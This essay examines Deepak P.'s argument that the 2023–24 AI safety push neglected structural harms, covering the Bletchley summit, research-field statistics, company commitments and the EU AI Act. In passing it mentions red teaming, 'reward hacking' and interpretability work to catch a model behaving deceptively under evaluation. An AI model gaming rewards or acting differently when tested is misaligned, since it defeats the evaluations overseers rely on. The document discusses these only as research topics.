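# Deepak P on who drove the AI safety surge of 2023–24 and how it influenced regulation

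## What Deepak P argued and what he means by safety

AI safety is work and policy meant to stop AI systems causing harm, but people disagree about which harms the term covers. Some use it to mean preventing accidents, criminal misuse and a loss of human control over very capable systems, while others also include discrimination, exploitation at work and damage to democracy. Research on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI, or "AI for social good" for short, is a parallel tradition with its own conferences and journals.

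In November 2023 the UK hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Around the same time the UK and the US each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, thought this new enthusiasm for AI safety neglected the harms that matter most. He argued that it came from governments and large companies, with little involvement from scholars who had spent years on AI and social good, and that it was already affecting regulation, particularly the EU AI Act.

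Deepak P., also known as Deepak Padmanabhan, is an associate professor of computer science, though The Conversation's profile, *Deepak Padmanabhan*, lists him as a senior lecturer. According to the profile, he specialises in AI ethics and is particularly interested in the political economy of AI (roughly, who owns it, who works under it and who profits). He first made his case in late 2023 in *AI safety*, a short opinion piece for the policy website Policy Circle. In 2024 he published a version in the journal *AI & Society*, and then an expanded text, *AI Safety* (2024). Its subtitle, "Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic", states his thesis.

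He spends few words on "necessary", since nobody wants unsafe AI. "Insufficient" means that a system can be safe, in the sense he thinks governments have in mind, and still do serious harm. He calls safety "possibly problematic" because, if the standard ignores some harms, a system that causes them can still pass and gain what he calls a "veneer of safety". The Policy Circle piece adds that big technology firms could use "Safe AI" labels against smaller rivals that struggle to meet the standard.

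### Three readings of "safety"

Deepak P.'s argument depends on what governments mean by "safe". He starts from the everyday word and tries out different interpretations of it, rather than taking a definition from an official document.

The narrowest meaning of safety is quality control, where software is safe if it does what its makers intended because testers have found and removed the bugs. He considers this a restatement of ordinary good practice, though he points to a remark in the UK institute's founding paper that there is "no common standard in quality or consistency". That remark is about AI developers' own safety research, not the quality of their software, so it doesn't really support this reading.

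A stronger reading of "safety" also includes resistance to attackers. Developers look for weaknesses by red teaming, in which a dedicated team attacks a system before its release. He has firmer evidence here, because two of the US institute's working groups were called "red-teaming" and "safety & security".

His argument depends on taking safety to mean that nothing undesirable happens *visibly*. In the Policy Circle piece, he calls visible harm "manifest harm" and finds a focus on it throughout the politics of late 2023: cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation at the UK summit, testing in the US, and the Indian prime minister's concern about deepfakes. He contrasts this with structural harm, which results from how a system distributes jobs, pay, services or suspicion, and which the person harmed often can't see.

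### The job applicant and the taxi app

In Deepak P.'s main example, an AI system rejects a woman's job application because of factors that correlate with gender or race. He takes it as settled that this harms her. Quality control could easily miss the problem, because nobody asked the developers to check every factor that might correlate with a protected characteristic, and it isn't a security failure either. The applicant may well have to notice it herself. She would usually bear the burden of proof too, and she has no evidence if the system gives no reasons for its decision. On his account, AI safety doesn't require the system to give reasons, so it can still count as safe.

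The earlier Policy Circle article uses the example of an invented ride-hailing app, Suber. Amir, a passenger, books a car, and the app's algorithm assigns the job to Ravi, a driver with high reliability ratings. Amir gets a safe and efficient ride. Alex, another driver, loses the job because of low ratings caused by circumstances beyond his control. Ravi does most of the work but gives up a large part of the fare to the app, and both drivers work under surveillance and constant pressure to perform. A safety check limited to harm to the customer would miss these effects on the drivers.

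Deepak P. doesn't separate the different kinds of invisibility in these examples. The applicant doesn't know what happened to her. Ravi presumably knows what he earns, and his harm is invisible only in the sense that a narrow safety standard wouldn't count it. An explanation might help the applicant, but it would do much less for Ravi, whose complaint is about the terms of the deal.

The distinction matters because Deepak P. puts so much weight on transparency. He describes three kinds:

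- **Technological transparency** opens up the source code and the training data.
- **Transparency of objectives** discloses what the system pursues, such as efficiency or maximum profit.
- **Decision-level transparency** attaches a justification to every individual decision.

The applicant needs a justification for her rejection, while Suber's drivers would learn more from the app's objectives. Deepak P credits the EU's General Data Protection Regulation with some attempt to open up code and data and to justify decisions, and says the safety debates have "hardly gone into" any of this. The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to disclose only safety results, and only to the government. He concludes that developers may stay opaque, because full transparency is expensive and invites embarrassing scrutiny, and safety as he understands it doesn't require it.

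### Does the applicant's case fall outside AI safety?

Deepak P. calls the applicant's case "a harm of misalignment", and for that term he cites a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*. The citation causes him trouble. The survey defines alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and it names four objectives:

- robustness (the system works reliably in varied conditions and under attack);
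- interpretability (people can understand its reasoning);
- controllability (people can direct it and step in);
- ethicality (it respects social norms and values).

The survey lists avoiding bias against specific groups under ethicality, and making decisions comprehensible to users under interpretability. Ji and colleagues also say that alignment makes up a significant portion of AI safety. So by the source Deepak P relies on, a hiring system that discriminates and makes decisions users can't understand fails two of the four objectives and is already an AI safety problem.

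He could answer that he is criticizing governments' enthusiasm, not the research field, and he would be partly right. Much of the interpretability work the survey describes is meant to help researchers look inside a neural network, for instance to catch a model that behaves deceptively under evaluation. That is quite different from an obligation to tell a rejected applicant why she was rejected. But he uses the field's own word for the harm while treating it as something safety overlooks, and he needed to explain why.

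This objection is weaker against the Suber example, because an app that maximises the platform's income is doing what its owner wants. Whether it is misaligned depends on whose intentions count, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that "human" can mean anything from one person to all of humanity.

If Deepak P's target is governments, his criticism can be checked against their documents. The UK government wrote its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* for the summit he was criticising, and published it beforehand, in October 2023. The paper's section on bias and fairness names job recruitment as a setting where biased decisions can have profound consequences. It also describes people who wonder whether their gender or race affected how an AI system treated them, and who struggle to find out because the models lack transparency. This is nearly the same case as the rejected applicant.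 The paper even describes discrimination from model bias as "a kind of alignment problem".

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, use this paper and the UK institute's list of "safety-relevant properties" as evidence that the meaning of safety has expanded. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the way ideas about harm expand over time, which can be downwards to milder cases or sideways to new kinds of case. "Bullying", for example, expanded downwards to include unrepeated acts and sideways to include adults at work. Fearnley and Habli start from the definition in safety engineering, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. They argue that AI safety has expanded beyond this definition, sideways to systemic injustice and existential risk, and downwards to emotional wellbeing.

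Their baseline looks a lot like Deepak P.'s manifest harm, which is direct, immediate and often physical. If they are right, he was describing an older meaning of safety that official usage had already started to move away from. The wider meaning also predates the 2023 summit. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, points out that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights addressed discrimination and bias under the heading of safe and effective systems.

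### Preambles and plans

Deepak P concedes that safety documents mention wider values. The UK institute's founding paper warns that AI could "concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few", and the December 2023 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, refers to democracy, human rights and dignity. But he argues that such language is part of the documents' motivation, and that their operational parts show "hardly any visible effort" to act on it.

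The summit's main text fits this description fairly well. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the EU endorsed, affirms the need to address human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability and bias mitigation, and calls all of these "critically important". It then turns to the "particular safety risks" of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Its agenda covers these risks but none of Deepak P.'s three kinds. It includes a shared scientific understanding of the risks, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and public research capacity. The declaration mentions transparency again, but there it means that developers should be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities.

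The UK institute's founding paper, which he cites, fits his argument much less well. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the line about unaccountable power comes from the ministerial foreword, as his argument would predict. But the paper's operational plans make societal impacts, including "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination", one of four priorities for early evaluations. Its possible research projects include techniques to analyse training data for bias and ways to measure the diffuse effects of putting AI into society.

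The institute had also run a test of this kind. The AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, described it on 9 February 2024, three days after the date Deepak P. gives for consulting the founding paper. Its researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with various interests and personalities, and had a language model play a friend giving career advice. They then changed the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations and compared the answers. In one example, when a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

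This result supports Deepak P.'s point about structural harm, since no single teenager could have spotted the bias from the advice they got. But he treats explanation as the way to catch hidden discrimination, and researchers at a safety institute found this bias without any explanation from the model. They changed one fact and counted the results, a method open to any body that can run the same query many times.

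The AI Safety Institute presented its summit demonstrations as illustrations for a broad audience, not as robust research. It planned more work on societal impacts, with a particular focus on psychological and epistemic effects (how AI affects people's minds and beliefs), but kept the details of its methods confidential. *Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that had interviewed dozens of people working on AI evaluation, found a more basic limit. Safety institutes were testing models such as GPT-4, not the products that companies build on them or the places where people use those products, and existing methods were "particularly poorly suited" to assessing effects on minoritised communities. A hiring tool is one such product, so the UK institute could have measured bias in the underlying model without learning how the tool treated the applicant.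 Even if it had found her case, it had no regulatory power to help her.

So "hardly any visible effort" is too strong for the UK, which had a plan and at least one real test. It is still true that the effort covered only the model and fell well short of reaching the person affected by the decision.

Deepak P. offers less evidence for his "veneer" claim. He lists racist predictive policing, discriminatory insurance pricing and poverty pay on gig platforms as harms that could flourish under the label of "safe AI". He cites reporting on such harms, but no case of a company defending such a system by calling it safe. His other evidence is that technology bosses liked the safety agenda, which "could be interpreted" as a sign that it didn't threaten them. This is a suspicion, though perhaps a reasonable one. The institute is the most obvious body to issue a "safe" label, but the UK government paper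 says that the goal of its evaluations is not to designate any system as "safe".

### Widen safety, or keep it narrow?

No one appears to have published a direct reply to Deepak P. The closest is an argument among other people about how the word "safety" should be used.

One side wants to widen the definition of safety. Some months before the summit, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House work on the AI Bill of Rights blueprint, published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers. They noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current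 systems. They consider protecting human rights, social justice and democracy part of making AI safe. Lazar also co-organised Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), which brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability in November 2023, so the two communities were not as far apart that month as Deepak P.'s account implies.

The other side thinks "safety" already covers too much. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the Bletchley Declaration had stretched the word to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping systemic harms out of safety assessments and adding psychological harm, which professionals have better tools to measure. Safety engineers work by identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, and the paper argues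 that systemic harms are hard to assess this way because they build up slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy as much as on the machine. Everything else, including social, political and economic harm, would come under "ethical AI".

The career-advice test suggests that they slightly understate what can be measured from a model's outputs alone, since it measured one form of discrimination that way. It didn't measure how such advice affects social mobility over twenty years, which is closer to what they mean by a systemic harm.

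Deepak P. doesn't fit fully into either camp. He treats safety as a narrow idea, as Fearnley and colleagues do, but considers that narrowness dangerous rather than a useful division of labour. The Policy Circle piece briefly takes a broader view, calling for an "inclusive, multi-dimensional" safety discourse, which Lazar and Nelson could accept. A broader definition wouldn't satisfy every critic, however. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, quotes Kamala Harris, then US vice president, defining AI safety to include threats to individuals, communities and "our most vulnerable populations", and observes that her speech still centred policymaking on "safe AI".

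Deepak P. differs from the narrow camp mostly in what he predicts. If equality law and labour law continue to protect the applicant and the driver, a narrow definition of AI safety does them no harm, and engineers can work on the part they know how to do. Deepak P. expects safety to take "the front seat" instead and draw regulators' attention away from everything else. The EU AI Act is the only regulation he offers as evidence that this had begun.

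## Who led the surge of attention in 2023 and 2024

Deepak P. first lists the research he thinks governments overlooked. The Association for Computing Machinery, computing's main professional body, had backed several conferences on AI and social good. FAccT (Fairness, Accountability and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics and Society) began in 2018. EAAMO, which deals with equity and access in algorithms, and GoodIT, on information technology for social good, followed in 2021. The journal *AI & Society* had been running for more than thirty years, while *AI and Ethics* started in 2021 and *Critical AI* in 2023. Deepak P. contrasts this work with the "AI safety buzz".

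Deepak P. thinks the last weeks of 2023 would have looked to an outsider "like a global coordinated action". The White House issued its executive order on AI on 30 October. The UK held its summit on 1 and 2 November, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among the guests, and both governments announced their safety institutes around the same time. South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits. On 13 December, ministers from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) met in New Delhi and promised to advance "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", as Business Today's *GPAI member countries unanimously adopt New Delhi declaration on AI* (2023) reported. Deepak P. points out that "safe" comes first. However, GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) opens by reaffirming older principles on "trustworthy AI" from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so the language of safety hadn't replaced the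 older vocabulary.

His sequence of events also starts late. Two open letters about the dangers of AI had already made news in the spring, and the White House had secured its first promises from AI companies in July. His claim that governments and corporations drove the surge could mean that they organised the events, made up most of the attendees, or supplied the ideas. He is mostly right that they organised the events, but much less right about the other two.

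### Who organised the events

Governments convened most of the meetings. The British government called and chaired the Bletchley summit, and published its five objectives on 4 September, two months before it began. India hosted the GPAI meeting, and the White House wrote the executive order.

Ministers or officials from Canada, Singapore and the UK chaired only four of the eight roundtables on the first day at Bletchley, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The other four chairs came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Stanford, the Carnegie Endowment and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and none came from a company. Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired the roundtable on frontier AI in society. Its published summary is close to what Deepak P. wanted, as it calls for evaluations that include "societal metrics" and take account of where people actually use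 a system.

On the second day, civil society representatives joined the meetings, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), but neither they nor any university was party to that day's agreement on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and ten companies or labs. It does mention "significant societal harms" as something to test for. Still, academics helped lead the discussion, and then governments and companies made the testing plan, which is roughly the pattern Deepak P. describes.

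### Who was in the room

The UK government's official attendance list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 46 organisations under academia and civil society, 40 under industry and related bodies, 27 governments besides the host, and seven multilateral bodies. Academia and civil society, the largest group, included the AI Now Institute, a persistent critic of big technology firms, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Both belong to the tradition Deepak P. says governments passed over.

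The headings make the academic side look slightly bigger than it was, because they count Cohere for AI, the research arm of the company Cohere, as academia and civil society. They also put the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi there, though it signed a set of safety commitments alongside AI companies six months later. On the industry side, UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* found that half of the 40 organisations were headquartered in the US.

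Many outsiders saw the summit much as Deepak P. did. On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling it "a closed door event". The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories complained that the summit dwelt on remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their own examples of harm were workers fired by algorithm and loan applicants profiled by identity or postcode. Cantwell-Corn reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* that the letter's organisers also planned to speak at a separate AI and Society Forum in London on 31 October.

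AI Now and Mozilla signed the letter and were also on the attendance list, so the complaint can't just have been about who was invited. But the invitations did leave a real gap. The list includes no trade unions, although union federations representing tens of millions of workers supported the letter. Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International signed it and aren't on the list either. Deepak P. says that scholars were missing, while the letter says that affected workers and communities were. The letter has the better case, because nobody at Bletchley represented people like his two taxi drivers in the way a union would.

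It is hard to infer influence from attendance. The list doesn't record which sessions an organisation joined or whether anyone acted on what it said. The list includes 120 organisations and governments, and the UK government counted about 150 representatives, so most of them must have sent only one person. The government had also set the objectives before those people arrived. It had held earlier events with bodies such as the Royal Society and the British Academy, and the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records a minister's claim that it gathered views from "hundreds of UK stakeholders", but this doesn't show whose views changed anything.

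### Where the ideas came from

The biggest omission in Deepak P.'s history is the earlier work on AI safety itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others, gave the field much of its technical agenda. It is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from a badly chosen objective or a careless training process. It sets out five research problems:

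- avoiding harmful side effects;
- preventing "reward hacking", where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task;
- supervising systems when checking their work is expensive;
- letting a system explore without doing damage;
- keeping it reliable in conditions that differ from its training.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) wasn't purely academic work, as its authors came from Google and OpenAI (then a non-profit) as well as Stanford and Berkeley. It also has the limitation Deepak P. worries about. It deals with accidents, which by definition are unintended by the designer, so it leaves out harms like those to Suber's drivers. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe took up a related problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), matching three of the 2016 problems to real cases and looking for what the technical framework had missed.

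Interest among researchers had also grown well before governments took up the subject. In the survey of machine learning researchers in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% thought the field should give AI safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey from 2016. Part of the increase may come from different definitions, since the later survey defined AI safety broadly enough to include making systems "more trustworthy".

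Two open letters followed in spring 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, cites the letters under the names of Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two academics who pioneered deep learning. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed the May statement, so it came from both academics and executives. Both non-profits attended the Bletchley summit that autumn.

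By 2023, the foundation Open Philanthropy had funded AI safety research for years. Deepak P. doesn't discuss philanthropy, which has no obvious place in his contrast between governments and corporations on one side and scholars on the other. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, follow earlier research in describing AI safety as a community that developed mainly outside universities, with shared methods and overlapping funders. This gives some support to his claim that universities weren't at the centre of it, but doesn't show that the ideas came from governments or companies.

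Academics also benefited from the summit. Participating countries backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Its outside reviewers included 14 companies and 19 civil society organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) trace their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, to the summit at Bletchley, where four of them, including Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, discovered how similar their research plans were.

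### Two research fields

Deepak P.'s case would be stronger if academics had shown little interest in AI safety before politicians did. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) provide a rough test in *AI Safety for Everyone*, because they closed their literature search on 1 November 2023, the day the summit opened. They searched two large academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning that also used a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and 117 more by following references from 11 influential papers. After screening, they kept 383.

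Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noisy data and outliers. The second largest was about poor monitoring of AI systems, which includes privacy violations and models whose reasoning nobody can follow. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. The number of publications had been increasing since 2016.

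This weakens the claim that scholars had little to do with AI safety. It does less to weaken his complaint about structural harm, because most of the work was engineering. The review can't settle that complaint, since it excluded papers too specific to one application, which might well have ruled out a study of a particular hiring tool. The search terms were also broad enough to include work on making image classifiers cope with blurry photographs, which the researchers may never have thought of as AI safety.

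The history supports Deepak P's account much better under a narrower definition of safety research. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including FAccT, AIES and EAAMO. They counted a paper as safety research only if it dealt with highly capable systems and dangers such as misalignment, misuse or loss of control. They found 34 such papers in 2020 and 160 in 2023, which was 1.5% of that year's total. The number then rose to 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when it was 6.4% of the total. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total over the whole period, so in 2023 they outnumbered safety papers by more than three to one.

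So most academic work on frontier safety, in this sense, came after governments had taken up the subject, but governments didn't necessarily cause it. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave researchers a powerful new kind of system to study, so they would probably have written many of these papers without any summit.

Silva and Oduro also found that only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences. These numbers support Deepak P.'s view that safety research and social-good research are about different things, though part of the gap arises because Silva and Oduro generally classified work on social bias as ethics.

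Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who works with whom. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 44.6% were purely about safety, 45.9% were purely about ethics, and the rest were mixed. Safety's share is larger than in Silva and Oduro's count partly because this study includes work on robustness and explainability. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community.

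The divide is real but probably less stark than that number suggests. Of those repeat authors, 51% had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also emphasize that 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration exists because a few people co-author a great deal. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-author links of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance.

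For Deepak P., this supports the idea that the two communities don't mix much. It weakens the idea that only one of them is scholarly, because both publish at the same big conferences. However, many authors at those conferences work for technology companies, and the study doesn't separate them from university researchers.

There is also little sign that attention to safety drew attention away from ethics. Ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's data rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and kept their share. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, cites two early studies that suggest the same, though he calls neither conclusive. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after the open letters. The other, an experiment, found that people who had read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of work on AI ethics.

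### What the companies promised

Deepak P.'s only evidence about corporations is that executives came to Bletchley and seemed keen. Oddly, he never discusses what their companies had promised, though those promises would have strengthened his case.

| Date | Who took part | What they promised or set up |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Eight voluntary commitments to the White House |
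| July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and best practice |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability | The White House commitments, with a slightly different scope |
| May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu | The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, for the summit in Seoul |

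The policy archive AGORA holds the July text as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test systems before release, share information about risks, protect their models from theft and let outsiders report weaknesses. They also promised to mark AI-generated content and use AI on major problems such as cancer. They would report what their systems can and can't do, including their effects on "fairness and bias", and study risks to society, including discrimination and privacy. The commitments therefore covered structural harm from the start, at least on paper.

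The small print limited this considerably. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that the July commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. A company could therefore keep every commitment without addressing a biased hiring tool that ran on an existing model.

By the Seoul summit, the emphasis had moved further towards severe risks. In the text AGORA archives as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 organisations promised to publish safety frameworks. Each would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme case, would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. A single paragraph repeats most of the White House promises, but the promise on reporting no longer includes "fairness and bias", and the one on research now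 refers only to "societal risks". These changes may only be the result of shortening the text, but they are still better evidence of the drift Deepak P. describes than anything in his article. They also fit Silva and Oduro's later finding that most of the companies' frameworks had no threshold for discriminatory harm.

### Who gains from a "safe" label

Deepak P. argues that safety suits big firms because they could earn a "Safe AI" label without changing how they make money, then use it against smaller rivals. He doesn't go as far as some other critics, who have suggested that executives invented the dangers to distract people.

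The economic argument is plausible, since outside testing and protection against theft are expensive and a company the size of Google can easily afford them. But the commitments of 2023 and 2024 are a poor example of this mechanism. They were voluntary, came with no official label, and applied to the most capable models, which few small firms could afford to build.

Motives are also hard to infer from who benefits. Amodei was writing about AI accidents in 2016, years before he ran Anthropic and before governments were likely to regulate such risks. He may well believe what he says about the risks and also run a company that gains from being known for safety.

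The Frontier Model Forum is better evidence of corporate interest. Its founders announced it five days after the first White House commitments. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* presents it as a way to advance safety research and support industry standards, and Anthropic (2023) lists sharing knowledge with policymakers among its aims. Confino's (2023) *Fortune* article, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described it as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby".

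The chance to help write the rules may matter more here than labels. The White House called the voluntary promises "an important bridge to government action" in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and the companies agreed to keep to them until regulation on the same issues came into force. At Bletchley, several participants said that such promises would eventually need a basis in law. If legislators started from these promises, they would be using a list of risks that the companies had already accepted.

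## Whether the safety debate changed the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI mainly by how it is used, with stricter duties for riskier uses. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) summarises the original scheme, which would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk systems, such as software that marks exams, would have to meet requirements on data, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security before companies could sell them. Spam filters and most other AI would face no new rules. Recruitment was listed as a high-risk use, so the law covered the rejected job applicant in Deepak P.'s main example from the start.

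The European Commission published this draft in April 2021. The Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal on it in December 2023. The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online.

### One sentence in a press release

Deepak P. bases his case on how the word "safety" is used. He found that the April 2021 draft used it many times, nearly always about people. It usually appeared alongside "health" and "fundamental rights", or in the phrase "safety component", a part whose failure could endanger people or property. He then quotes the Parliament's December 2023 press release on a deal to ensure that AI in Europe "is safe, respects fundamental rights and democracy", where "safe" describes the AI. He infers that the safety of people has "arguably" become secondary, and that enthusiasm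 for AI safety has started to make structural and other hidden harm a lower priority.

But the wording wasn't new. The first objective in the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 draft is that AI systems "are safe and respect existing law on fundamental rights". The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, eleven months before the Bletchley summit, and called for "safe AI that respects fundamental rights" in the title of its press release. The text of the release (*Council of EU*, 2022) repeats the Commission's objective almost word for word. By December 2023 this was a stock phrase, and the Parliament had added democracy to it.

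The same words are unlikely to have taken on a new meaning after a summit on AI safety, given the rest of the European Parliament's release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its title refers to rules for "trustworthy AI", and the text uses "safety" in the older sense, listing it with health and fundamental rights as things high-risk systems could damage. The Parliament also announces that citizens will be able to complain about AI systems and receive explanations of decisions that affect their rights. Deepak P. thought the safety debate was neglecting this decision-level transparency. Earlier in his article, he had remarked that the Act began before the safety enthusiasm and struck "a distinctly different tone".

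### The draft and the law

Comparing the 2021 draft with the law the EU adopted, Regulation 2024/1689, is a fairer test than relying on a press release. The draft's first recital (one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law) includes "a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights" among its aims (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2021)206*). Article 1 of the adopted law, in the European Commission's online edition, has a longer version that adds democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection, and aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. In both texts, safety means the safety of people, which AI might harm.

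The negotiators also added a right for individuals. Under Article 86, people can ask an organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect them about as seriously, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, says it successfully campaigned for this right, which is still in the Act after the July 2026 amendments.

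Article 86 would only partly help the applicant. She would have to ask the employer for the explanation, which might mention a gap in her career but not that such gaps correlate with gender. According to a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc, the article's practical effect is likely to be limited because the General Data Protection Regulation already contains an equivalent right and the new one covers only high-risk systems.

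A second addition, the fundamental rights impact assessment, would probably not cover her. According to Recital 96, the organisations that must carry one out before using a high-risk system are public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain others such as banks and insurers. An ordinary private employer isn't among them.

The negotiators also changed the rules on insurance and policing, where Deepak P. feared that a "safe AI" label could hide discrimination. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) added insurance to the draft's high-risk list that November and removed police crime analytics from it, but the final deal banned some predictive policing. None of these provisions would increase taxi drivers' share of the fare.

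So the law deals with structural harm more explicitly than the draft did, but it still disappointed the groups that had campaigned on the issue. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, published *EU AI Act* (2023) the day after the deal. In it, EDRi's policy adviser Sarah Chander called the agreement "mostly a shell of the AI law Europe really needs". Developers had wide discretion to decide that their systems weren't high-risk. Police, migration and national security authorities had exemptions. The ban on emotion recognition covered workplaces and schools but not policing or borders, where EDRi thought the technology did most harm. In another joint statement, which AlgorithmWatch (2024) published the following April, a coalition regretted "many missed opportunities" to protect rights.

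These complaints are about the harms that Deepak P. cares about, but they point to a cause unrelated to AI safety. The gaps EDRi lists mostly benefit developers, police forces and border agencies, and EDRi says member states had pushed for even looser limits on facial recognition.

### The rules for the most capable models

Another part of the Act provides better evidence for his claim. The final law has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks, and it puts extra duties on developers of those with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, test them with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are close to what AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023, and the 2021 draft contained nothing like them.

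Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024) and TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* together cover most of the Act's drafting. Member states take turns holding the Council's presidency. In 2023, these models were usually called "foundation models".

| Date | Who | Position on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission | Model developers should cooperate with companies that build on their models |
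| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency | No requirements for general-purpose AI |
| May 2022 | French presidency | Some of the high-risk duties extend to general-purpose AI |
| December 2022 | Council, under the Czech presidency | Similar, with the details left for later |
| June 2023 | Parliament | Duties for all foundation models |
| Autumn 2023 | Commission | Two tiers, with stricter duties for the most capable models |
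| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy | Self-regulation, with no penalties at first |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council | Two tiers, both with binding duties |

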